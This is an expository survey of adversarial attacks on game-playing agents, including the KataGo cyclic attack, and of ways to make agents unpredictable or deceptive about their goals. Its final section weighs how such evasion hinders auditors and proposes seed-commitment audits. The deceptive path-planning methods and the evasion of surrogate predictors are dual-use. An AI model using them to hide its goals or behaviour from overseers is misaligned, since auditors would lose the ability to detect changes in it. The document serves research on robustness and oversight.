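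Exploitability is also a crude measure for games like chess. A strong player with one obscure weakness and a player that always resigns are equally exploitable, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also considering how much training the challenger needs.

Ordinary matches can understate a weakness too. The trained Leduc player lost 0.72 points per hand to a near-equilibrium opponent, about 30 percent of what it would have lost to a best response. By the exact measure, it was slightly more exploitable than the random player.

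Training a challenger takes a lot of computing power. For large games, Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing power. Without training an opponent, it searches for situations in which an agent does badly.

### A shortcut in poker

Lisý and Bowling's local best response needs no training either. It requires the tested program's strategy, which gives the probability of each action with every possible hand. The test then proceeds as follows:

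1. It starts by treating all hands the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the program, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. If the program usually raises with aces, for example, a raise makes aces more likely.
3. On its own turn, it picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.

The third step is a crude assumption, but the method plays legal poker, so its average winnings are still a lower bound on exploitability.

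Lisý and Bowling tested four no-limit poker programs that simplify the game by grouping similar hands, including the second and third best from a 2016 competition. Each lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. The top three programs in the competition had played each other almost evenly, with margins below 0.024 big blinds per hand, so those results did not reveal this weakness.

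A fifth program distinguished all hands but considered only four betting options. When the test used the same four options, the test lost 536 per hand, although an exact best response with those options would have won 90. With 56 options in the last two betting rounds, the test won 2,403 per hand. A blocking test can be misleading in the same way if the blocker is allowed to use only one kind of obstacle or to place it only next to the agent.

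### An adversary that never stands up

A challenger's success does not by itself show that it anticipated the agent's moves. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) found a blocker that won by confusing its victim, a humanoid runner that had to get past it and cross a finish line. Bui and colleagues later used this simulated contest, You Shall Not Pass, among others.

Earlier researchers had trained the runner against past versions of its opponent for hundreds of millions of time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent of the runner's training. They used PPO and rewarded the blocker only for winning. The blocker could observe the runner's actions but had no access to the internals of the runner's network.

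The resulting adversary falls to the ground and lies in contorted positions without standing up. The runner falls over even though the two never touch. The adversary won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for the ordinary blocker.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often each blocker won.

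| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Hiding the ordinary blocker made the runner lose more often, as expected if the runner needs to see an obstacle to avoid it. Hiding the adversary almost eliminated the runner's losses, so the adversary must have won because the runner could see it. Bui and colleagues ran the reverse test, hiding the victim from the adversary.

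Gleave and colleagues also tested a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all. Each won less than 1 percent of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. The adversary had found particular postures that disrupted the runner's network. The runner's policy was already stochastic, but this randomness did not protect it.

In sumo, a player loses if it falls, so the adversary could not use the same strategy and instead learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One opponent fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

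Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's wins to around 10 percent. However, a runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. A runner that trained against both lost to the ordinary blocker 57 percent of the time, up from just under half. When Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against these runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first had. This time they tripped the runners by lying in their way, so the extra training may have removed the original confusion but left the runners open to physical obstruction.

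*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example that is closer to exploiting a habit of movement. Its agents could not see their partner's position, so an adversary could not use its own position to confuse them. Instead, the adversary learned to exploit a frozen policy that relied on the two agents moving around each other clockwise. The policy received a reward of 240 with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with the adversary.

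### Superhuman Go programs

The humanoid runner was not an especially capable agent, so its weakness might have come from poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. It plays better with more visits, which are roughly the positions it examines before a move. With 4,096 visits, it was already much stronger than the best human players.

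The challenger also used a tree search. On KataGo's turns, the search used a copy of KataGo's network to predict the likely reply, which made the copy an almost perfect surrogate. The challenger trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo that it could beat, then against stronger ones. This gave it the early successes that the chess challenger had lacked.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers then prohibited such passes and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture.

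This cyclic attack won 97 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move and 72 percent with ten million. Searching ten million visits would take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher needed no access to the network and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

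KataGo lost because it misjudged rings of stones, and randomizing its moves would not fix this weakness. Go, like chess, has an optimal deterministic policy because players take turns and see the whole board. Predicting KataGo's moves helped the adversary reach positions with these rings, but a player that judged the rings correctly would have avoided the capture.

#### Attempts to defend them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and by May 2023 it had lost all 50 test games against a new network using only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 percent of games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

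In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of those two alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how new attackers did against each defence.

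| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
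| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other successful attacks all used rings, which differed in size, position or the stones inside. Each variant got past a defence that had stopped earlier ones, even though people find the differences minor.

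The win rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and KataGo had different numbers of visits. The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. But it had used less than 5 percent of the computing power that went into the defended program, so a longer or better attack might have won more often.

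Over the nine rounds, training the attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders against known ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, especially if researchers find ways to generate attacks with less computing power.

#### The position in 2026

In August 2026, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat even the best Go programs by playing deliberately messy, foolish-looking moves. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, Ke said the method can work even after giving the program nine stones. The method resembles the cyclic attack, so his claim suggests that the weakness persists. But Ke gave no win rates and did not say which versions were vulnerable, so the 2024 results remain better evidence of how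 well the defences work.

A month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). His first win, with a two-stone handicap, was by four and a half points after 290 moves (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). Shin appears to have won through ordinary strong play, so the result does not show whether KataGo can now resist the cyclic attack.

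### Controls for a test of blocking

A challenger can show that an agent is vulnerable without showing how much of the agent's loss comes from being predictable. To measure this, a tester can run the same agent against a series of blockers, each with one more advantage than the last. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Blocker | Agent's success (invented) | Drop from the row above | What the drop measures |
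|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | – | – |
| Random, with the same number of blocks | 84% | 12 points | Harm from obstacles in random places |
| Frozen surrogate | 58% | 26 points | Benefit of predicting the agent's usual behaviour |
| Refitting surrogate | 41% | 17 points | Benefit of learning during the test |
| Exact knowledge of the policy | 29% | 12 points | Harm the agent avoided because the surrogate made mistakes |

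In this example, the agent loses 55 points to the refitting blocker, 12 because of obstacles in general and 43 because of the blocker's better aim. Shymanski and Sen's main test used only the refitting blocker, so it can't separate these two effects.

The random blocker has to place as many obstacles as the others. Giving every blocker the same number of attempts per step does not ensure this, because failed trips last longer and give a successful blocker more chances to place obstacles. One solution is to give every blocker the same budget, such as five obstacles per trip. Another is to record when the surrogate-guided blocker places its obstacles, then have the random blocker place one at each of those times.

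Kujur's pursuit grid had this kind of mismatch. Random removal deleted about 1.5 actions per turn when all five were available, while learned removal normally deleted one. Learned removal did more harm with fewer deletions, so the mismatch probably made its advantage look smaller.

The frozen surrogate should be trained on as many recorded steps as the refitting one uses at a time. Otherwise, any difference between their results could come from the amount of data. Recording those steps while a random blocker is active also helps, so that the data include some detours. If the agent is frozen too, any remaining benefit of refitting comes mainly from data on the situations this particular blocker creates. If the agent is still learning, refitting also helps the surrogate keep up with its changes.

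The blocker with exact knowledge uses a copy of the agent's policy instead of the surrogate, but it should place obstacles by the same rule. If it could also plan ahead, the last drop in performance would reflect both better prediction and better planning. For a stochastic policy, the copy should give only the probabilities of the agent's moves, not the result of each random draw.

Even this blocker may be far from a best response. For example, it might always block the agent's next square, even when closing a distant doorway would do more harm. A tester can therefore also train a challenger with the same obstacle budget to make the agent fail.

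All the blockers should face the same trained agents, with the same starting squares and goals, so that the tester can calculate each drop in success rate separately for every agent. A thousand trips are enough to measure one agent's success rate to within about three percentage points. But in Shymanski and Sen's test, the success rates of agents trained the same way had a standard deviation of up to nine points, so testing more agents would usually help more than running more trips.

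Finally, a tester can remove the obstacles from the agent's observation, while leaving them on the grid, to check whether seeing them confuses the agent. Normally it should do worse when it can't see them. If it does better, seeing the obstacles was causing it to make mistakes, and making its moves harder to predict would not solve that problem.

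## Making an agent harder to anticipate, and what it costs

An agent can make itself harder to anticipate by choosing its actions partly at random or by misleading observers. Both defences can lengthen its trips and confuse people who have good reasons to predict what it will do, such as teammates, bystanders and auditors.

### Three ways to randomise

The simplest method is uniform noise, as in epsilon-greedy exploration.

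Maximum-entropy learning adds a bonus for randomness, measured by entropy, to the agent's reward. Entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the action the agent takes. In base 2, a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice that is always the same has none. For a single decision, the agent learns to take each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value and the temperature τ sets the size of the bonus.

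A third method derives the probabilities from the game between agent and blocker, as minimax-Q does. The table compares all three methods in the one-step game where way A is worth 3 points and way B is worth 1, assuming the agent learned these values without a blocker.

| Method | Takes A | Average with no blocker | Average against the worst blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, ε = 0.2 | 90% | 2.80 | 0.10 |
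| Maximum entropy, τ = 1 | 88% | 2.76 | 0.12 |
| Maximum entropy, τ = 2 | 73% | 2.46 | 0.27 |
| Even split | 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Game-derived mixture | 25% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

With either added noise or maximum-entropy learning, the agent still favours A because A is worth more. That higher value also gives the blocker reason to close A, so the game-derived mixture takes A least often. Raising the temperature can at most make the agent split its choices evenly. However, when there is no blocker, the game-derived mixture earns only half of what the agent could get.

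*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that maximum-entropy learning gives the best worst-case result when an adversary can change the rewards within a certain set. But a blocker that can reduce either move's value to zero is not limited to that set.

#### Narrow passages and equal routes

Noise can greatly reduce an agent's chance of crossing a narrow passage. Suppose an agent with ε at 0.2 has to cross a ledge ten squares long and one square wide, where a step off either side ends the trip. At each step it goes forward 85 percent of the time, back 5 percent and over the side 10 percent, so it gets across only about 31 percent of the time. With walls instead of drops, it always gets through but needs 12.5 steps on average instead of 10. The noise doesn't hinder a blocker in either case, because the blocker knows that the agent has to come along the passage.

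On open ground where right and up are equally good, the agent can choose between them by coin toss at every square without lengthening its path. It still crosses a ten-by-ten grid from corner to corner in 18 moves. A blocker can predict only half of the moves until the agent reaches the top or right edge. After that, every move is forced, with about three remaining on average.

Tossing a coin at every square is also safer than tossing one at the start to choose between the two routes along the edges, because a blocker that watches the trip knows the rest of an edge route after the first move. If the blocker instead secretly closes one link in advance, both methods hold its chance of stopping the agent to one half, the minimum-cut limit.

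The agent could also choose uniformly among all 48,620 shortest routes. This gives the route 15.6 bits of entropy, the most possible without lengthening it. The agent can do this without planning the route in advance, by going right with probability r/(r + u) when r moves right and u moves up remain. This fits a general result cited in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), that an agent needs no memory to maximise the entropy of its path. But a route that is harder to guess as a whole can include moves that are easier to guess. With nine moves right and three up remaining, this agent goes right 75 percent of the time, while the coin-tossing agent does so half the time.

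A designer can also require the agent to succeed, and randomise its actions only as far as that allows. Chen, Li and Yin (2022), in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, compute policies with the highest possible entropy per step among those that complete a task with probability 1. An agent with such a policy would walk straight along the ledge and randomise its movements only on safer ground.

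### Randomising above a reward floor

Often the designer can accept some loss of reward but not an unlimited one. Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006), in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, look for the most random policy that still earns a required minimum. They assume that the adversary knows the agent's policy and its current state, but know nothing about what the adversary can do or wants. Their problem is to

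maximise Σ w(s) · H(s), subject to expected reward ≥ E

Here H(s) is the entropy of the agent's choice in state s, w(s) is the expected number of visits to that state, and E is the reward floor. If the floor equals the highest possible reward, the solution is the most random of the optimal policies, one that chooses randomly among equally good routes.

Solving this problem directly can be slow, so Paruchuri and colleagues also developed faster approximations. One requires the agent, in every state, to take each action with at least β times the probability it would have if the agent chose uniformly at random, where β is a fraction. The method adjusts β until the expected reward meets the required minimum. On average, it was seven times as fast as the direct method, which achieved only about 10 percent more entropy.

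The methods were tested on ten simulated problems in which a drone patrolled 28 to 40 regions. When the drone had to earn at least half the maximum reward, it could reach the highest possible entropy. When it had to earn the maximum, its policy was deterministic, presumably because the rewards were random numbers and no two options were exactly equal.

The researchers measured security by counting the yes-or-no questions an adversary would have to ask to learn the drone's action in each state. The number rose with entropy, reaching about nine over the whole problem at an entropy of 8. The drone was therefore harder to predict, but the researchers did not simulate any attacks. High entropy also does not ensure a good result against a blocker. In the one-step game, requiring the agent to earn at least 90 percent of the maximum reward forces it to take A at least 85 percent of the time, so a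 blocker that closes A holds it to 0.15 points.

*Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) later extended the idea to agents that see only part of their situation. It shows that such an agent can be no more unpredictable than one that sees everything.

### Random patrols at an airport

*Coordinating randomized policies for increasing security of agent systems* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2009) bases the choice of method for randomising patrols on what the patroller knows about its adversary. A patroller that knows roughly what an attacker wants can set its probabilities by modelling the encounter as a game, instead of simply maximising entropy.

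Police at Los Angeles International Airport adopted this second approach with a program called ARMOR. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) reports that the program began choosing the locations of vehicle checkpoints in August 2007 and scheduling dog patrols in the terminals in November 2007. Here the police do the blocking, and the attackers watch for a pattern in where the checkpoints and patrols appear.

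ARMOR models the problem as a Stackelberg game in which the police, as the leader, commit to a mixed strategy. It accounts for the chance that a checkpoint catches an attacker, the damage from a successful attack, and several possible types of attacker. More valuable targets therefore get more protection, but none gets it on a fixed timetable. Officers can override the schedule. Because their changes could make it predictable again, the program alerts them if they repeatedly choose a low-probability option or forbid a high-probability one.

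A player can gain by committing to choose at random, with probabilities its opponent knows. In a small example from Pita and colleagues, the leader gets 2 points in the only equilibrium without randomness. If it commits to choosing evenly between its two options, and the follower knows this, it gets 3.5 on average. If it commits to choosing the first option slightly less than two thirds of the time, it gets almost 3.67.

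Officials judged the checkpoint trial a success and moved ARMOR into routine use in February 2008, according to *Police behaving predictably*. The airport's police chief called the trial very successful, according to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where researchers developed the program. These are the opinions of the people who ran and used the system. Attacks on airports are so rare that six months without one would be little evidence of whether the random schedule had deterred anybody.

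### How much randomness an agent needs

An agent that randomizes its choices needs random numbers that its opponent cannot predict. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) showed that perfect play over n rounds of matching pennies takes n random bits. Even in an approximate equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than γ per round by changing strategy, each needs (1 − γ)n bits. With 90 coin tosses for 100 rounds, a player has to make ten predictable choices, and an opponent that knows the player's strategy can win all ten. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extend the question to a large class of games that includes all two-player zero-sum games.

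These requirements are small for a computer. The coin-tossing agent on the ten-by-ten grid uses about 15 random bits per trip. An agent can take A a quarter of the time by tossing two coins and taking A only if both land heads.

Most programs use pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed calculation produces from a starting value called a seed. An opponent with unlimited computing power could try every seed and keep those that fit the agent's past moves. A long secret seed is enough against an opponent with limited computing power if the generator is cryptographically secure, meaning no feasible calculation can distinguish its output from true randomness. Such generators exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which cryptographers assume but have not proved.

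Ordinary simulation software often uses weaker generators. The Mersenne Twister, for example, has an internal state of 19,937 bits, and each output bit is a simple sum of some of them. An observer that knew how the agent turned these outputs into moves could work out the state from roughly 20,000 coin tosses, or about 1,400 trips across the grid, and then predict every later toss. A small decision tree would be very unlikely to find this pattern, so a test against such a surrogate would probably not reveal the weakness.

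### Hiding the destination

A randomised agent can still give away its goal. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) shows that the solution to the reward-floor problem is also a maximum-entropy policy. The exact probabilities in such a policy reveal how the agent's reward ranks all possible policies, including those that lead to different destinations. An observer with enough data could therefore learn the agent's goal without being able to predict each move.

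To hide its goal, an agent has to consider what an observer will conclude from its movements. *Deception in Optimal Control* does this by making the agent's reward depend on the observer's belief. In its three-goal grid, the agent gains 10 points for each step at its true goal if the observer believes it has a different goal, and loses 10 if not. Because the planner's state includes both the agent's position and the observer's belief, choosing how to deceive becomes an ordinary planning problem, provided the agent knows how that belief changes.

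After each move, the observer usually keeps its belief about the agent's goal, but 10 percent of the time it switches to one of the goals that the agent just approached or reached. An agent that goes straight to its goal and stays there eventually loses 10 points per step. The best deceptive policy earns about 3.9 points per step on average. Under this policy, the agent stays at its goal until the observer discovers it, walks towards another goal until the observer switches its belief to that one, and then returns.

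The agent earned less when it could not see the observer's belief, but still much more than when it went straight to the goal. Banning it from both false goals considerably reduced its earnings, but banning it from one made almost no difference, because it could feint towards the other. The same feint works every time because the observer has no memory of earlier deceptions.

#### Keeping several goals plausible

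Other methods try to keep the true goal from looking more likely than the alternatives. Suppose again that an agent starts at (1, 1) and might be heading for A at (9, 1), B at (1, 9) or C at (9, 9). If its goal is C, it can go right seven times before turning up. An observer that compares path lengths will consider A and C equally likely during those moves, and the agent still arrives by a shortest route of 16 moves.

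Concealment lengthens the trip more if the goal is A. Each move up makes C look more likely, but it adds two moves to the trip because the agent has to come back down later. Going up twice lengthens the trip from eight moves to twelve.

Ambiguity methods based on reinforcement learning apply the same idea to larger problems. For each possible goal, the agent estimates how much value its past actions would have wasted if that were its true goal. It then chooses actions that make progress while keeping several goals plausible. These methods assume that the agent knows how the observer infers goals and that the observer's way of inferring them doesn't change.

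### An observer that learns from every trip

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested what happens when the observer learns from its mistakes. Their agents moved in eight directions across grids measuring 49 or 100 squares on a side, with obstacles and five possible goals. The observer was an LSTM, a neural network that reads sequences. It read the agent's positions, and had trained on the paths of an agent that always took the shortest route.

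Each run lasted 400 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. In each episode, the observer saw the first 40 to 60 percent of the trip and assigned a probability to each goal. Afterwards it received the whole path and the true goal and updated its network once.

Under these conditions, a fixed deceptive route soon stops working. Suppose an agent always approaches C by first walking towards B. An observer trained on shortest paths will initially predict B. After seeing the same detour end at C several times, it will predict C as soon as the detour begins. In the experiments, a fixed ambiguity method did well at first, then lost its advantage in this way.

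Cao and colleagues also tested a "naïve" agent that updated its policy after every episode to lower the probability the observer assigned to its true goal. This agent's goal also became easier to infer, because each update prepared it for the observer it had just faced, and the observer had changed by the next episode.

#### How DeMP works

Their own method, Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP), updates the agent at two levels.

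1. After each episode, the agent receives the observer's probabilities and adjusts its policy. Besides the usual reward for a short trip to the goal, it gets a bonus of (1 − P) times the reward for arriving, where P is the probability that the observer gave to the true goal. If arriving is worth 100 points and P is 0.3, the bonus is 70. A further term favours trips that leave the observer's probabilities close to even.
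2. After every two episodes, a second update changes the parameters the agent had before those two adjustments. Its purpose is to find a starting point from which the next adjustments will work better.

The observer gave the true goal a lower probability under DeMP than under any other method, throughout the 400 episodes and on both grid sizes. DeMP's routes became more varied over time, while the naïve agent's stayed similar. Both agents used the same maximum-entropy learning algorithm, so the entropy bonus alone does not explain the difference. DeMP's trips were slightly longer.

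Cao and colleagues attribute the advantage to a term in their equations that accounts for how the observer will change. But to save computing time, their program omits second-order derivatives, which this part of the theory relies on. Calculating the term exactly would also require knowledge of the observer's network, and the agent receives only the network's predictions. The results are therefore better evidence that the two-level update works than that this term explains why. Changing routes often enough to keep the observer's data out of date might have much the same effect.

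It is also unclear how often the true goal changed. In one description, it changed every episode, while another suggests it was chosen once per run. If the goal stayed the same for 400 episodes, an observer could ignore the agent's path and name the previous episode's goal.

#### The pirate test

Leading the observer to assign the true goal a low probability is useful only if it helps the agent reach that goal. Cao and colleagues therefore added pirates that tried to intercept the agent on a grid with many random obstacles. The pirates started at random positions, moved as fast as the agent, and took the shortest path to whichever goal the observer considered most likely.

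Cao and colleagues froze the agents and observers after 50, 200 and 400 episodes and ran 100 trials for each combination. The capture rate rose with the number of episodes for every method, but it rose most slowly for DeMP, which also had the lowest rate at all three stages. They plot these rates without printing the values, so the ranking of the methods is clear but the size of DeMP's advantage is not. With 100 trials, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

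DeMP thus delayed the observer's progress without stopping it, and it had the help of being told the observer's predictions after every trip. A real agent would seldom get this help, because an opponent has no reason to report its predictions. The agent might infer them from where the pirates went, but this would give it less information, especially if the pirates were trying to mislead it.

### Does unpredictable movement pay?

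Many animals vary the direction in which they flee, and biologists have long assumed that this makes them harder to catch. In *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022) tested this assumption with 28 blue acaras, a predatory fish. A robot under the tank used magnets to move an artificial prey item, which fled when a fish came within 27 centimetres. Each fish had 20 trials. For some fish, the prey always fled at the same angle to the fish's approach, and for others the angle was random each time.

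The random prey took no longer to catch than the predictable prey. Fish that faced predictable prey learned to approach faster when the prey was going to flee directly away from them. Fish that faced random prey could not do this, so they approached at intermediate speeds and accelerated harder when the prey fled partly towards them. This compensated for their lack of information, although it may have used more energy.

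The experiment could have missed some benefits of randomness. The analysis left out trials in which the fish failed to catch the prey within ten seconds, so it measured capture time but not how often prey escaped. The prey also fled fairly slowly and in a straight line after its first turn, which gave the fish time to respond. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou suggest randomness may work better against predators that ambush their prey and cannot change course once they strike.

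The same difference probably matters for artificial agents. Randomising its moves does little to protect an agent from a pursuer that can see each move and react in time, because that pursuer gains little from prediction. Randomising should help more against a blocker that has to place its obstacle in advance, because that blocker relies much more on prediction.

Other animal studies are mixed. *Condition dependence of (un)predictability in escape behavior of a grasshopper species* (2023) cites a simulation in which people acted as predators and found unpredictable prey significantly harder to catch. In *Virtual prey with Lévy motion are preferentially attacked by predatory fish* (2023), fish attacked simulated prey twice as often when it mixed short and long straight movements as when it moved more erratically. They also tended to attack prey that was turning less at the time. The experiment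 measured which prey the fish chose, not whether they could catch it. In *Prey movement, size, and glossiness interact to impact praying mantid attack behaviors* (2025), praying mantises did not improve with practice. The erratic movements in half of the treatments may have kept them from learning, but the study did not test this directly.

### The cost to teammates and bystanders

People and machines that work with an agent also need to anticipate it, so research on robot motion, including work by Dragan and colleagues in 2013, often tries to make robots' behaviour easier to interpret. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) distinguishes legible behaviour, which reveals the agent's goal, from predictable behaviour, which makes its next steps easy to guess. Obfuscation, the opposite of legibility, hides the goal.

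An agent may also need to take a longer path to make its goal clear to an observer. Lepers and colleagues simulated an agent in a maze where the observer could see only some squares. To show which goal it was heading for, the agent repeatedly returned to a visible square before going on. Judging by the movement penalties, this lengthened one trip from about 14 moves to 16, and another from about 12 to 20.

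Rewarding predictability can also keep an agent from reaching its goal. When Lepers and colleagues rewarded an agent only for predictable actions, it went into a corner and kept trying to move down. The observer, which could not see it there, correctly predicted "down" every time, and the agent never reached its goal. Adding a small penalty for every step solved the problem.

Teams lose reward when randomness disrupts their coordination. Paruchuri and colleagues simulated two drones that had to destroy a landmine on one of two roads without communicating. The drones had to fire at the same road or receive a heavy penalty. Unlike the single drone, the pair could not reach the highest possible entropy by giving up half of their reward. In one case, cutting the mismatch penalty to a twelfth raised the entropy they could achieve from 1.87 to 2.53 with the same minimum reward.

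Teammates can avoid this conflict if they share a secret seed. Each can then predict the others' random choices, but the opponent cannot. This works only as long as nobody captures or copies the seed. It does not help bystanders, since an operator cannot give the seed to everyone on the street. The agent should therefore randomise choices such as which road to take, but not whether it stops for a pedestrian.

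### The cost to oversight

An auditor, like an opponent, may need to predict what an agent will do. Both may use the same tool, since the decision trees that SAD-RL trains agents to evade can also explain a neural network. If this training works, it also makes the trees worse at explaining the agent.

Randomness can make it harder to notice that an agent has changed. If a deterministic agent should go right in a certain situation and goes up instead, an auditor can detect the change from a single observation. If a randomized agent should go right or up with equal probability and begins to go right 60 percent of the time, the auditor needs about 150 observations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

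Making the agent fully legible would help the blocker as well as the auditor. An agent that reveals its goal early gives a pursuer more time to get there first, and a simple surrogate model is enough to predict an agent with simple, regular habits.

The conflict is less severe if the auditor has better access to the agent than the opponent does. An opponent usually has to learn from the situations it observes, while an auditor may be able to examine the agent's parameters, run its policy in any situation, or fit a much larger surrogate. Training the agent to evade a small decision tree then does little to hide it from the auditor. But an auditor who sees only the agent's behaviour has much the same access as the opponent, and training against a surrogate could make the agent unpredictable to both.

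#### A known policy with secret draws

One possible compromise lets auditors inspect the policy, including the probability of every action, and keeps only the random draws secret. They can then check that the agent never takes a forbidden action and that its probabilities are acceptable. ARMOR already works partly this way. Milind Tambe, one of its developers, says in *Police behaving predictably* that even someone with the software and all its inputs could not reproduce a schedule, and compares the task to predicting the rolls of 50 dice.

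The operator can also let the auditor check the draws after each trip. Before the trip, the operator chooses a new seed and gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that does not reveal the seed but would not match a different one. After the trip, the operator discloses the seed, and the auditor can replay every choice and detect any departure from the policy without waiting for 150 observations. The disclosed seed does not help an opponent predict the next trip, which uses a new one.

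If an opponent also learns the policy, the policy's safety depends on its probabilities. In the one-step game, the game-derived mixture keeps its guarantee, but a blocker that knew any of the other mixtures would know to close A.

Deceptive policies differ in the same way. A feint towards B stops working once an observer knows that the agent makes it only when heading for C. But if the agent always begins with the same seven moves to the right, whether it is going to A or C, even an observer that knows this rule can't tell which goal it is heading for until the eighth move.
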